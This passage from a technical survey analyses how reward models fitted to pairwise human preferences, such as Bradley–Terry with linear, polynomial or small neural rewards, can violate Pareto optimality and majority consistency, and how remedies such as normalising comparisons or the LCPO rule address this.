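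Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, ran into the same problem when simulating the construction and solved it by setting δ = 2, so that voters with weights (1, 1) do prefer c′. This fix also works for Bradley–Terry, whose second weight is close to zero when ε is small, but it is less general because the proof needs a small δ for some other losses.

The simulation used ε = 0.01, p = 0.6 and voters noisy enough to pick c′ over c only about 62% of the time, although every voter's underlying preference is for c′. Rawat varied the number of comparisons per pair from 5 to 2,000 and ran each setting 30 times. The Bradley–Terry fit violated the axioms in a larger share of runs as the amount of data increased, and it violated both in all 30 runs at 2,000 comparisons per pair. More data brings the fit closer to the weights that minimise the expected loss, and those weights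 rank the pair wrongly.

### Other losses

For most other convex losses, the argument needs only small changes. Since a beats b by the same vote as b beats c, convexity means putting b's reward halfway between the other two never gives a higher loss than putting it elsewhere. If the loss is strictly convex, halfway is the only optimal position, and the second feature again gets zero weight.

The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so it can have many optima. With a 60% majority, the loss is lowest when r(a) = 1 and r(b) is anywhere from 0 to 1. The corresponding weights run from (1, −1) to (0, 1), and (0, 1) ranks c′ above c, so the reversal is no longer certain. With any majority above two thirds but short of unanimity, the only optimum is (1, 0), and the argument holds again. The general proof therefore chooses p to suit the loss, then makes δ small enough for the reversal to hold at every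 optimum. Ge and colleagues show that a suitable p always exists.

A few strictly convex losses need a separate argument because they fall below ℓ(0) only when the rejected response has the higher reward. An example is (x − 1)², which is lowest when the rejected response's reward is higher by 1. With this loss, a single voter and two candidates at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to violate both axioms, because minimising the loss ranks the voter's less preferred candidate first. The theorem includes this case only for completeness, since nobody would train a reward model with such a loss.

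### Why the fit gives up a unanimous preference

Every voter prefers c′ to c, so the loss on this pair keeps falling as the reward for c′ rises further above the reward for c. But a linear reward can only change the difference between them by changing weights that the other 14 comparisons also depend on.

How strongly each comparison affects the weights follows from the derivative of the loss. For a pair a and b, it pulls the weights by

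(share who prefer a − predicted share) × (x_a − x_b),

where x_a − x_b is the difference between the two feature vectors. In the three-candidate fit, c′ and c have almost equal scores, so the predicted share is about 50% and the true share is 100%. This is by far the largest error in the model. But the difference vector is only (−ε, δε), so the pull is about (−ε/2, δε/2), which shrinks to nothing as the two candidates get closer. The other candidates are one or two units apart, and they resist any change in the weights with a force that does not shrink.

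Repeating a comparison has the same effect as making its difference vector longer. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the comparison of c′ with c would have to occur roughly 25 times as often as each of the others for the fit to rank c′ and c correctly.

Respecting the unanimous preference for c′ over c would raise the three-candidate loss only slightly. With δ = 0.5, c′ outranks c only if θ₂ is more than twice θ₁. If θ₁ is positive, b must then lead c by more than three times as much as a leads b, although the same 60% back both preferences. The lowest three-candidate loss is 2.026 without this requirement and 2.030 when c′ must at least tie with c. So when ε is very small, the fit reverses the unanimous preference, and this lowers the three-candidate loss by only about 0.2%.

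Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure as competition over the limited size of the weight vector. If all the voters have the same ranking, nothing limits this size. Scaling up the right weights then brings the total loss as close to zero as we like, as it does with a consistent set of single labels, so the fit recovers the correct ranking even if some of the difference vectors are very small.

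Disagreement removes this option. If voters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the loss has one term that falls as the reward gap widens and another that rises. Their weighted sum is lowest when the majority's choice leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and grows without limit as the gap widens further. Disputed pairs therefore penalise large weights along their difference vectors. If those vectors span the feature space, they limit the weights in every direction, much as an explicit cap on the length of θ would. Comparisons that are frequent, or that have long difference vectors, then have the most influence on the direction of the fitted θ.

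Hollender and Kraiczy isolate this effect with an example that removes disagreement by having only one voter and imposes the cap directly by requiring θ to have length 1. The three candidates are P at (1, 0), Q at (0, 0) and R at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's weights are (0.5, 1), which give rewards of 0.5 for P, 0.05 for R and 0 for Q, so the voter ranks P ≻ R ≻ Q. The table gives the Bradley–Terry loss on each comparison for the voter's weights, rescaled to length 1, and for the weights (1, 0).

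| Weights | P over Q | P over R | R over Q | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter's own, (0.45, 0.89) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1.34 |

The weights (1, 0) rank R below Q, although the only voter prefers R, and still have the lower total loss. Ranking R and Q correctly reduces the loss by just 0.07, because the two are so close together that no weights of length 1 can separate them by more than 0.14. P is about one unit away from both, so putting all the available length into the first feature reduces the loss more. The best weights of length 1 point about three degrees away from (1, 0) and also rank R below Q. Any weights of length 1 that rank all three candidates correctly have a loss of at least 1.49.

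As R moves closer to Q, the comparison between them contributes a loss close to ln 2 whatever the weights are, and R's comparison with P becomes a duplicate of Q's comparison with P. The total loss approaches 2 · ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ln 2, which depends only on θ₁ and is lowest at (1, 0). Without the cap, scaling up the voter's own weights enough would eliminate nearly all the loss and restore the right order.

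### How few candidates it takes

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that under Bradley–Terry with complete data, a fitted linear reward can't reverse a unanimous preference among three candidates that lie in a plane but not on one line. A linear reward can then produce any differences between the three scores, so the linear fit gives the same differences as a fit with free scores, and that fit respects unanimity. Three candidates on one line are also safe if the voters' rankings are feasible. Only two rankings are then possible, one the reverse of the other, so voters either agree about every pair or split on every pair.

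Four candidates are enough for a linear reward to reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example by duplicating a single point, and a version with round numbers shows that the problem already arises with three candidates. Suppose the first feature measures helpfulness and the second harmlessness. Two thirds of the votes go to a principle that considers only helpfulness, and one third to a principle that considers only harmlessness. The responses are at (0, 0), (3, −2) and (4, −3), so each gain in helpfulness comes with a loss of harmlessness, and the two principles rank the responses in opposite orders.

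The Bradley–Terry fit gives these responses equally spaced scores of 0, 0.47 and 0.94, in the majority's order. The only weights that produce those scores are about (−0.47, −0.94), which penalise both helpfulness and harmlessness. The first feature alone puts the responses at 0, 3 and 4. Even spacing requires reversing the sign of the second feature, which puts them at 0, 2 and 3, and then subtracting some of the first. PO holds on these three responses because the principles disagree on every pair. But any new response that is better than an existing one on both features will score lower than it.

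The failure also occurs between responses in the data if we add a fourth response at (0.01, 0.01). This response is more helpful and more harmless than the one at (0, 0), so both principles prefer it. Including its comparisons changes the weights to about (−0.02, −0.31). Both weights are still negative, so the fitted reward is about 0.003 lower for the fourth response than for the one at (0, 0).

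The argument for three candidates extends to higher dimensions. With d features, a linear reward can give up to d + 1 candidates any score differences, as long as no candidate's features are a weighted average of the others' (allowing negative weights that still add up to 1). A few responses to one prompt, each described by hundreds of features, will normally meet this condition, in which case they can't cause a reversal on their own. A reversal becomes possible when the same weights must score responses to many prompts. In an experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues on real preference data, a reward with 768 features scored 2,000 responses to 500 questions, and the linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed some unanimous preferences.

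## Do richer reward models or better-balanced data restore unanimity?

A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference because the same few weights must fit every comparison, and comparisons between distant responses affect those weights most. Hollender and Kraiczy study whether developers can fix this while keeping loss-based training, either by making the reward more flexible or by changing the comparisons. They prove that polynomials and small neural networks still reverse unanimous preferences on some data, and that evenly spread comparisons of equal length restore unanimity for linear rewards but not majority consistency.

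### Polynomial rewards

The voters' reward functions are still linear, but the learned reward may be any polynomial of degree at most d, so with two features x and y it can use terms such as x² and xy. Theorem 1 covers every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and rising at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss. For each degree d, there is a profile with only two features and three voters on which the polynomial with the lowest loss violates both PO and PMC.

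Two of the voters care only about x and the third only about y. The first two candidates, c₀ and c₁, are both at (0, 0), and every later candidate has a higher x and a lower y than the one before it. The voters therefore split two to one on every pair except c₀ and c₁. If each point could have its own score, exactly one set of scores would minimise the loss (with c₁'s score fixed at 0), and it would rank the points as the majority does.

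Hollender and Kraiczy next place the candidates so that a bad reward produces exactly these scores. The reward is −x − y, which penalises both features. They draw d parallel lines, from y = −2x + 1 to y = −2x + d, and put d + 1 candidates on each. A candidate with score r on line j goes at (r + j, −2r − j), where −x − y equals r. Later candidates have a larger r and the same or a larger j, so x rises and y falls, as the voters' rankings require.

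No other polynomial of degree d or less gives the same scores. If one did, its difference from −x − y would be zero at every candidate. Along each line, this difference is a polynomial in one variable with degree at most d and d + 1 zeros, so it is zero along the whole line. A polynomial of degree at most d that is zero on d parallel lines is a constant times the product of d factors, one for each line. The difference is also zero at the origin, which lies on none of the lines, so the constant is zero.

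Finally, we move c₀ to (δ, δ), where δ is small and positive, so that all three voters prefer c₀ to c₁. The best polynomial stays close to −x − y, by the continuity argument that Ge and colleagues used for linear rewards. It gives c₀ a reward of about −2δ, below c₁'s reward of 0, so Pareto optimality fails. PMC fails too, because two of the three voters share a ranking that the simple reward x would produce.

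The construction takes d(d + 1) + 2 candidates, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10. The candidates' positions depend on the degree. Theorem 1 shows that every degree fails on some data set, but for any given data set, a high enough degree removes the problem. For example, a polynomial of degree 7 can give eight distinct points any scores. If the comparisons are complete, it therefore ranks the eight candidates on which quadratic rewards fail by Borda, as free scores do, and respects every unanimous preference.

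Matching the free scores prevents misranking only among the responses in the data. With the three responses that traded harmlessness for helpfulness, a linear reward already matched the free scores perfectly but would have misranked new responses. A polynomial that fits every score in the data can also misrank new responses that fall between those in the data.

### Neural networks

Theorem 3 extends the PO failure to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With two features, a network of width d adds up d terms, each of which is zero on one side of a line and changes linearly on the other, so its reward surface consists of flat pieces that meet along at most d lines. For every width of at least 2, the parameters can be given a finite size limit under which the best network reverses a unanimous preference on some profile. The limit guarantees that a best network exists, and the proof also works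 with any larger finite limit.

As with polynomials, the proof makes a bad reward optimal. This reward falls as x + y rises, in d parallel strips, each steeper than the last. Each strip holds so many candidates that any other network must have a flat piece covering three that don't lie on one line. Three such points determine the piece, so a network with the same scores must have the same d slopes. If the slopes are chosen suitably, all the lines along which the network bends must be parallel, and none can bend the surface near the duplicated candidate. The reward there falls as either feature rises, so a copy moved by (δ, 2δ) scores lower although every voter prefers it.

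This requires 27 candidates for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. The theorem mentions only Pareto optimality, but the same data also show a violation of pairwise majority consistency, because two thirds of the voters rank by x and a single ReLU term could produce their ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks on fixed features, and to transformers of fixed architecture, with suitable limits on the parameters. Both proofs so far rely on every optimal reward sloping the wrong way near the duplicated candidate, which is harder to show for a deep network because it can produce the same scores in many more ways. A proof would show that no fixed architecture guarantees PO, but it wouldn't show that ordinary data cause violations.

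### More detailed features

A developer can also make the features more detailed. In the earlier example with five voters and three colours, three voters rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. If the features can't distinguish red from green, those two colours share a score, and the fit puts blue ahead of both by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This matches the majority preference for blue, but it leaves red and green tied even though all five voters prefer red to green. If the features distinguish all three colours, the fit ranks them red, blue, green, which restores the unanimous preference but reverses the majority preference for blue over red.

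The loss shows the same exchange. The lowest conceivable loss would come from predicting the share of voters correctly on every pair. To measure how far a reward falls short, let w be the true share on a pair, w̄ the average share over all pairs that have the same features, and q the reward's prediction. Write D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is the extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p. Then

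excess loss = average of D(w‖w̄) + average of D(w̄‖q).

The first term comes from preferences that can't be inferred from the features, and the second from those that can be but that the scores don't reproduce. The split is exact because the reward must make the same prediction for all pairs with the same features.

| | Red and green look the same | All colours differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden by the features | 0.231 | 0 |
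| Visible but not reproduced | 0 | 0.111 |
| Total excess loss | 0.231 | 0.111 |
| Fitted ranking | Blue, then red and green tied | Red, blue, green |

More detailed features can't raise the lowest achievable total excess loss, since a reward can always ignore the added detail, but they may not lower it either. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, the lowest excess loss is 0.057 whether the features distinguish none of the candidates or all of them. The loss moves from the first term to the second. A more flexible reward doesn't help with such cycles either. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to detect any cycle in the majorities.

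### Treating a comparison as a direction

The other repair keeps the reward linear and changes the data. A voter with weights v prefers b to a exactly when ⟨v, b − a⟩ > 0, so the voter's choice depends only on the direction of b − a. A pair that differs by (−0.1, 0.05) therefore gets the same votes as one that differs by (−2, 1). The length of b − a affects only how the comparison enters the loss.

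This lets Hollender and Kraiczy extend PO beyond the candidates in the data to every pair of responses that could arise. A linear reward θ satisfies PO over all directions if ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0 for every direction x with ⟨v, x⟩ > 0 for all voters v.

The six-candidate counterexample looks worse by this standard. Its voters have weights (1, 4) and (−1, 0), and they agree on every direction between 90° and 166°, measured anticlockwise from the first feature's axis. The fitted weights, about (0.22, 0.09), reverse the voters' shared preference in directions above roughly 112°, about 70% of that range. Only one of these reversals appears in the data, for the pair c′ and c at 153°.

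Farkas' lemma gives an easier test. If the voters agree on at least one direction, then θ satisfies PO over all directions exactly when it is a sum of the voters' weight vectors with nonnegative coefficients, not all zero. The weights (−0.47, −0.94) from the helpfulness and harmlessness example fail because no such sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a negative entry.

### Evenly spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a positive result for an idealised data set in which comparisons cover all directions uniformly and every difference vector has length 1. On such data, a loss-based rule satisfies Pareto optimality over all directions if at least two voters have different directions and the loss is convex, bounded below, never decreasing and rising at zero (Theorem 4). The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

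The proof relies on the distribution of comparisons being unchanged by rotation, so rotating θ and a voter's weights v together doesn't change that voter's loss. For a θ of given length, the loss depends only on the angle between θ and v, and it falls as the angle shrinks.

Now suppose that θ reverses a unanimous direction x of length 1, so ⟨θ, x⟩ < 0. (If θ only ties on x, a slightly different unanimous direction gives a strict reversal.) Reflect θ in the plane perpendicular to x, which gives

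θ′ = θ − 2⟨θ, x⟩x.

The reflection keeps the length of θ, and for each voter

⟨θ′, v⟩ = ⟨θ, v⟩ − 2⟨θ, x⟩⟨x, v⟩.

Here ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative and ⟨x, v⟩ is positive, so ⟨θ′, v⟩ is larger than ⟨θ, v⟩ for every voter. The new weights θ′ make a smaller angle with every voter and reduce every voter's loss, so θ was not optimal. Hollender and Kraiczy reach the same conclusion by rotating θ towards x.

For Bradley–Terry, the same symmetry makes the fitted θ point exactly along the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. This is because, at the minimum of the loss, the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses equals the average the model predicts. The observed average points along the mean of the scaled weight vectors, and the predicted average points along θ. If two thirds of voters care only about helpfulness and one third only about harmlessness, θ points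 along (2, 1), so the fit rewards both and gives helpfulness twice as much weight. The three unbalanced responses led to negative weights on both.

The formula also shows why the majority can still lose some comparisons. If 60% of voters have weights (1, 0) and 40% have (0, 1), the fit points along (0.6, 0.4), about 34° from the majority's direction, and goes against the majority on about 19% of all comparisons. PMC over all directions would allow only (1, 0), and would require a jump to (0, 1) as soon as the first group fell below half. Theorem 5 shows that every strictly convex loss covered by Theorem 4 fails PMC in this setting, for a similar reason. At an even split, symmetry puts the fit halfway between the two groups, and a slight change in their sizes moves it only slightly. In the abstract of the conference version, Hollender and Kraiczy wrote that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic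 guarantees". In the revised paper, they prove this only for PO and question whether PMC is desirable here.

### When lengths depend on direction

Uniform comparison directions do not restore unanimity by themselves. Proposition 1 gives a Bradley–Terry example in which the directions are uniform but the lengths follow an ellipse, so vertical comparisons are slightly longer than horizontal ones. One voter has weights along (1, 1) and slightly more than half the votes. The other voter's weights point in almost exactly the opposite direction, so the two agree on only a thin wedge of directions.

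If the comparisons had equal lengths, the fit would point between the two voters, very close to (1, 1). A longer vertical difference needs less weight to produce the same gap in reward, so the ellipse tilts the fit towards the horizontal axis. If vertical comparisons are 10% longer, the tilt is about one degree, which is enough to move θ outside the range between the voters and reverse a unanimous preference.

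The violation is slight and depends on two voters who nearly cancel each other out, but it shows that the equal-length condition can't simply be dropped. Hollender and Kraiczy relax it by letting lengths vary at random, provided they have the same bounded distribution in every direction and for every voter.

### Normalising and reweighting real data

Normalising means dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. It removes the differences in length and leaves linear voters' preferences unchanged. In the counterexample by Ge and colleagues, with a 60% majority, δ = 0.5 and very close copies, normalising changes the fitted weights from about (0.27, 0) to about (0.03, 0.91). The fit then ranks c′ above c and agrees with the majority on all 15 pairs.

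But normalising doesn't make directions uniform. Suppose again that helpfulness has two thirds of the votes and harmlessness one third. Nearly all comparisons have length 1 and lie at −10° or −50°, so in these the more helpful response is always less harmless. The weights (0.64, −0.37) give the more helpful response a lead of ln 2 in both directions, which exactly matches the two-to-one vote, but they give harmlessness a negative weight. Suppose the data also include comparisons at 85°, where one response is much more harmless and slightly more helpful. If each disputed direction is 50 times as common as this one, the fitted weights move only to about (0.72, −0.20), which still rank that response lower even though the voters unanimously prefer it.

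Reweighting can help by making the rare comparison count for more. If the data had no comparison near 85°, reweighting the other two directions would change nothing, because the fit already matches both exactly, and the developer would have to collect new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for such gaps with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the normalised difference vectors vary most.

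In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found the length effect in real reward models. Among pairs with the same prediction error, training updates were larger when the model's internal representations of the two responses were further apart. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the weakest updates. For example, a correct piece of code and a copy with one fatal error can have almost the same representation.

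Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by a running average of the distances divided by that pair's distance. They trained two small language models as reward models on two data sets of 80,000 comparisons. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in the four settings, and accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. In the setting with the largest gain on reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. They did not test PO, and RewardBench scores can't show whether a model reverses a unanimous preference, because the benchmark records one correct answer per pair instead of several voters' opinions.

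NormBT also differs from the normalisation in Theorem 4 because it changes how much each pair counts, but its loss still depends on the full difference in reward. With fixed features and the elliptical data of Proposition 1, NormBT's weights would not prevent the failure. The same 10% difference in length would tilt the fit by about 1.4 degrees, compared with one degree for the ordinary loss.

What counts as uniform also depends on the units chosen for each feature. If a developer doubles the scale of the harmlessness feature and then balances the directions again, the fit still puts twice as much weight on helpfulness as on the rescaled feature, which means the two have equal weight in the original units. PO holds in both cases, but the choice of units has changed the reward's tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding space has a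 natural reference distribution that could settle this choice.

They also don't establish how many comparisons a developer would need, since Theorem 4 assumes a continuous distribution of directions. With three principles and 768 features, the weights that satisfy PO over all directions lie in a three-dimensional slice of the weight space. A fit to finite data will almost always fall slightly outside that slice and so reverse some unanimous preference. If the fit is close to the slice and the nearest point in the slice gives every principle substantial weight, the two options in each reversed pair score nearly the same under all three principles.

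## Is it enough to know which response the majority prefers?

A linear reward fitted to individual votes can reverse a unanimous preference, and it can miss the majority ranking even when some linear reward would produce it. Ge and colleagues first tried to fix this by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's preference, which guarantees pairwise majority consistency. They then proved that with a linear reward, no rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality.

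### Penalising only broken majorities

The modified loss is

L_maj(θ) = Σ 1[w(a≻b) > 1/2] · ℓ(⟨θ, x_b⟩ − ⟨θ, x_a⟩),

which Xiao and colleagues later used with free scores and the Bradley–Terry ℓ. The minority's votes no longer count, so under Bradley–Terry a larger lead for the majority's choice always lowers the loss on that pair.

By Theorem 3.6, a linear rule minimising this loss satisfies PMC if ℓ never decreases and falls below ℓ(0) somewhere, even if ℓ isn't convex. For the proof, suppose a feasible majority ranking exists and the weights θ* produce it without ties. Subtract a constant from ℓ so that its lower limit is 0, which doesn't affect the optimisation. If we multiply θ* by a growing number c, the majority's choice in each pair leads by c times its original lead, so every term of the loss approaches 0, and so does the total. Any other ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong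 order, which means the majority's choice in that pair scores no higher than its rival. That pair's term is then at least ℓ(0), which is above 0, so the rule must return the majority ranking.

In the six-candidate counterexample, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the weights (1, 4) produce the majority's ranking. Multiplying these weights by 100 reduces the total Bradley–Terry loss on majority labels to about 0.00014, while every other ranking has a loss of at least 0.69. Fitting to majority labels therefore preserves the unanimous preference for c′ over c, which the ordinary fit reversed.

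The proof works only if the weights can grow without limit. In Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example, the majority's choices are that voter's choices, so the two losses are identical. The best weights of length 1 still rank R below Q. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer caps the length of θ or adds a strong enough penalty on large weights.

### Why PO looked within reach

A majority-only rule that satisfied PO would also satisfy PMC. Suppose a feasible majority ranking exists. The majorities would be the same if every voter had submitted that ranking, so a majority-only rule must give the same output in both cases. In the unanimous case, PO requires that output to be the majority ranking.

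A rule can't violate PO on a profile where it returns the majority ranking, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. So if the modified loss ever violates PO, it must be on a profile where the majority preferences form a cycle, some pairs tie, or no linear reward can produce the majority ranking.

### The compromise that cannot come first

Ge and colleagues use nine candidates, each described by four features. Candidates A, B, C and D each have a 1 on a different feature and 0 on the others, so A is at (1, 0, 0, 0) and D is at (0, 0, 0, 1). Their opposites, −A to −D, have a −1 in place of the 1. The ninth candidate, M, is a compromise that is moderately good on every feature, at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

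Like a* in the seven-candidate example, M can never have the highest linear reward. It gets at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight candidates gets all of it. Yet M can be everyone's second choice, and then it may beat each rival by majority. Here is one of the profiles that Ge and colleagues print, with weights that produce each voter's ranking:

| Voters | Weights | Ranking of the first five |
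| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1) | B ≻ M ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2, 1, 0.1) | C ≻ M ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3, 1, 0.2) | C ≻ M ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 1) | D ≻ M ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C |

The four opposites follow in reverse order, so the first voter's list ends −D, −C, −A, −B. Every voter gives M a reward of 0.32, just above the 0.3 for the candidate in third place.

M beats A by 5 votes to 0, B by 4 to 1, and C and D by 3 to 2 each. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A, all by 3 to 2. M, A, B, C and D each beat every opposite unanimously, and the majorities among the opposites are the reverse of those among A, B, C and D.

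There are three more profiles with exactly the same winner on all 36 pairs. What changes is how many voters stand behind each win. The table shows how many of the five voters prefer each candidate to M:

| Candidate | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Profile 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A majority-only rule must return the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking must put some candidate above M. If the candidate is A, the rule violates PO on profile 1, where all five voters prefer M to A. If it is B, C or D, the rule violates PO on profile 2, 3 or 4, respectively. If it is one of the opposites, the rule violates PO on every profile. This proves Theorem 3.7, which states that every majority-only rule with a linear reward fails PO. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the positive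 result of Xiao and colleagues is compatible with this theorem only because their rewards are unrestricted.

The Bradley–Terry version of the modified loss ranks M fifth even though M beats all eight rivals by majority, so the fit reverses a unanimous preference on each of the four profiles. Its fitted weights are about (2.78, 2.78, 1.87, 1.87), which give M a reward of 1.86. The 20 comparisons in which an opposite loses push all four weights up, and when the weights are all positive, M's reward is only four fifths of their average.

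Choosing the output at random doesn't avoid the theorem either. Each possible output violates PO on at least one of the four profiles, so whatever probabilities the rule uses, it violates PO with probability at least 1/4 on at least one of them.

### Three voters are enough

Ge and colleagues remark that their construction has a majority ranking which is merely infeasible. That doesn't fit the printed profiles, since A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. It does fit a simpler version of the argument, which also needs only three voters:

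| Never first | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, M, A, C, D | C, M, A, B, D | D, M, A, B, C |
| B | A, M, B, C, D | C, M, A, B, D | D, M, A, B, C |
| C | A, M, B, C, D | B, M, A, C, D | D, M, A, B, C |
| D | A, M, B, C, D | B, M, A, C, D | C, M, A, B, D |

Each row is one profile. Three of the four candidates take first place once each, M is always second, the rest follow in alphabetical order, and the opposites come last in reverse order. A candidate outranks M, or an alphabetically earlier rival, only for the one voter who puts it first. The majority ranking is therefore M, A, B, C, D, −D, −C, −B, −A in every row. It has no cycle, but it puts M first, so no linear reward can produce it. Whichever candidate a majority-only rule places above M, there is again a row in which every voter ranks M above that candidate.

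This construction requires four features. With only three, and M never in first place, the other two candidates would share all the first places. One of them would get at least half, so M would no longer beat it.

### When every ranking is available

With free scores, majorities are enough to guarantee PO, because Copeland scores satisfy it and depend only on majorities. Voting theorists say that x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats (the definition is slightly longer when there are ties). If everyone prefers x to y, then x covers y, and we can tell whether x covers y from the majorities alone. Any rule that ranks x above y whenever x covers y, as Copeland scores do, therefore respects every unanimous preference, along with some preferences that are not unanimous.

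*A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (2015) shows that, given only the majorities, the candidates certain to be Pareto optimal are exactly the uncovered ones. A candidate is Pareto optimal if voters don't unanimously prefer some other candidate. For any pattern of majorities, there is a profile that produces it in which voters unanimously prefer some other candidate to each covered one. A rule that uses only majorities must therefore choose an uncovered candidate to guarantee a Pareto-optimal winner.

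In the nine-candidate example, M covers every other candidate, so it is the only safe choice for first place. The rule can put M first when every ranking is feasible, but a linear reward has to put a covered candidate first, and we can't tell from the majorities which covered candidates the voters have unanimously rejected. The 2015 result almost proves Theorem 3.7, but the profiles used to prove it may include voters whose rankings no linear reward could produce. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem with profiles in which every voter has a linear reward.

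### What a majority label leaves out

A linear reward sometimes has to go against a majority, and then the size of each majority matters. In profile 1, M beat A 5–0, B 4–1, and C and D 3–2 each. From these counts, a developer can see that A must stay below M but D need not. The weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 1), which belong to two of the voters, put D first and M second and respect every unanimous preference. If the labels record only which response the majority preferred, a developer can't distinguish a 51% majority from a 100% majority, and so can't tell which one the reward may go against.

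Keeping the counts is necessary but not sufficient. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss uses the full vote shares, and on profile 1 it still places A above M by about 0.5. It trades off the fifth vote for M over A against the other votes, whereas PO requires treating that unanimous preference as a constraint.

How much information a developer loses by storing only majority labels depends on who the voters are. When at most one person labels each comparison, which Xiao and colleagues describe as the usual practice, there is no vote share for a single pair to lose. With small panels, unanimity is weak evidence that the whole population agrees. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. A large and varied population may also have few unanimous preferences to preserve.

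The loss of information is easy to avoid when the voters are a few written principles, as in the work of Hollender and Kraiczy. If a developer compares every pair of responses under each of three principles, all three verdicts are known exactly. Reducing them to one majority label merges the 3–0 verdicts with the 2–1 verdicts, and the three-voter profiles show that this can be enough to make PO unattainable. Storing all three verdicts takes very little space, and a rule can then impose the 3–0 preferences as constraints before applying any majority preference.

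## Which linear rules satisfy both axioms?

A rule with a linear reward can satisfy both axioms if it uses unanimous preferences as well as majorities. Ge and colleagues designed such a rule, called leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO). It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference, and among these it follows the Copeland scores as closely as a linear reward allows, starting from the top of the ranking.

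### Filling the ranking from the top

The rule works in four steps:

1. Compute each candidate's Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which all voters agree.
3. Go through the candidates from the highest Copeland score down, and give first place to the first one that some θ can rank first while also ranking every unanimous pair correctly.
4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way from the remaining candidates, and continue to the bottom.

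"Leximax" refers to this order of priority. The rule puts the best available candidate first, even if that makes the rest of the ranking worse, and only then fills second place.

Steps 3 and 4 need a way to tell whether a suitable θ exists. Suppose the rule has already fixed p₁, …, p_r in the first r places and is testing candidate c for the next one. The test looks for a θ with

⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ ≥ 1

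for every pair (a, b) in which a must outrank b. These are the unanimous pairs, each fixed candidate with the next one (p₁ over p₂, and so on), p_r over c, and c over every candidate not yet placed. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly, with nothing to maximise. The 1 on the right rules out ties without ruling out any feasible ranking, because any θ that puts the required pairs in the right order can be scaled up until the smallest gap is 1. If a solution leaves some other pair tied, a tiny change to θ breaks the tie and keeps the required order.

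With m candidates, the rule needs at most m − 1 tests for first place, because the last candidate must pass if all the others fail. Second place needs at most m − 2, and so on, for a total of at most m(m − 1)/2. That means solving up to 45 small programs for ten responses, but almost two million for the 2,000 responses in the experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues.

### Seven candidates, worked through

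The seven-candidate example that showed why PMC needs the words "if feasible" also shows how LCPO handles an infeasible majority ranking. The candidates are X = (1, 0, 0), Y = (0, 1, 0), Z = (0, 0, 1), their opposites −X, −Y and −Z, and a* = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

| Voter's weights | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0.2, 0.1) | X ≻ a* ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ −Z ≻ −Y ≻ −X |
| (0.2, 1, 0.1) | Y ≻ a* ≻ X ≻ Z ≻ −Z ≻ −X ≻ −Y |
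| (0.2, 0.1, 1) | Z ≻ a* ≻ X ≻ Y ≻ −Y ≻ −X ≻ −Z |

The majority ranking is a*, X, Y, Z, −Z, −Y, −X, so the Copeland scores run from 6 for a* down to 0 for −X. All three voters prefer each of a*, X, Y and Z to each of −X, −Y and −Z, which gives 12 unanimous pairs. The voters split 2–1 on the other nine pairs.

LCPO tests a* for first place, and the program has no solution, since a* can never have the highest linear reward.

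X is next, and θ = (10, 2, 1) passes the test. The rewards are 10 for X, 3.25 for a*, 2 for Y and 1 for Z, then −1, −2 and −10 for the opposites of Z, Y and X. The same weights pass every later test, because after X they rank the remaining candidates in Copeland order. Seven programs therefore produce the whole ranking, which is the same as the first voter's. It reverses one majority preference, the 2–1 preference for a* over X.

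The linear Bradley–Terry fit to the same votes has weights of about (2.8, 2.4, 2.0). It also agrees with all 12 unanimous preferences, but ranks a* fourth, behind X, Y and Z, and so reverses all three 2–1 majorities for a*.

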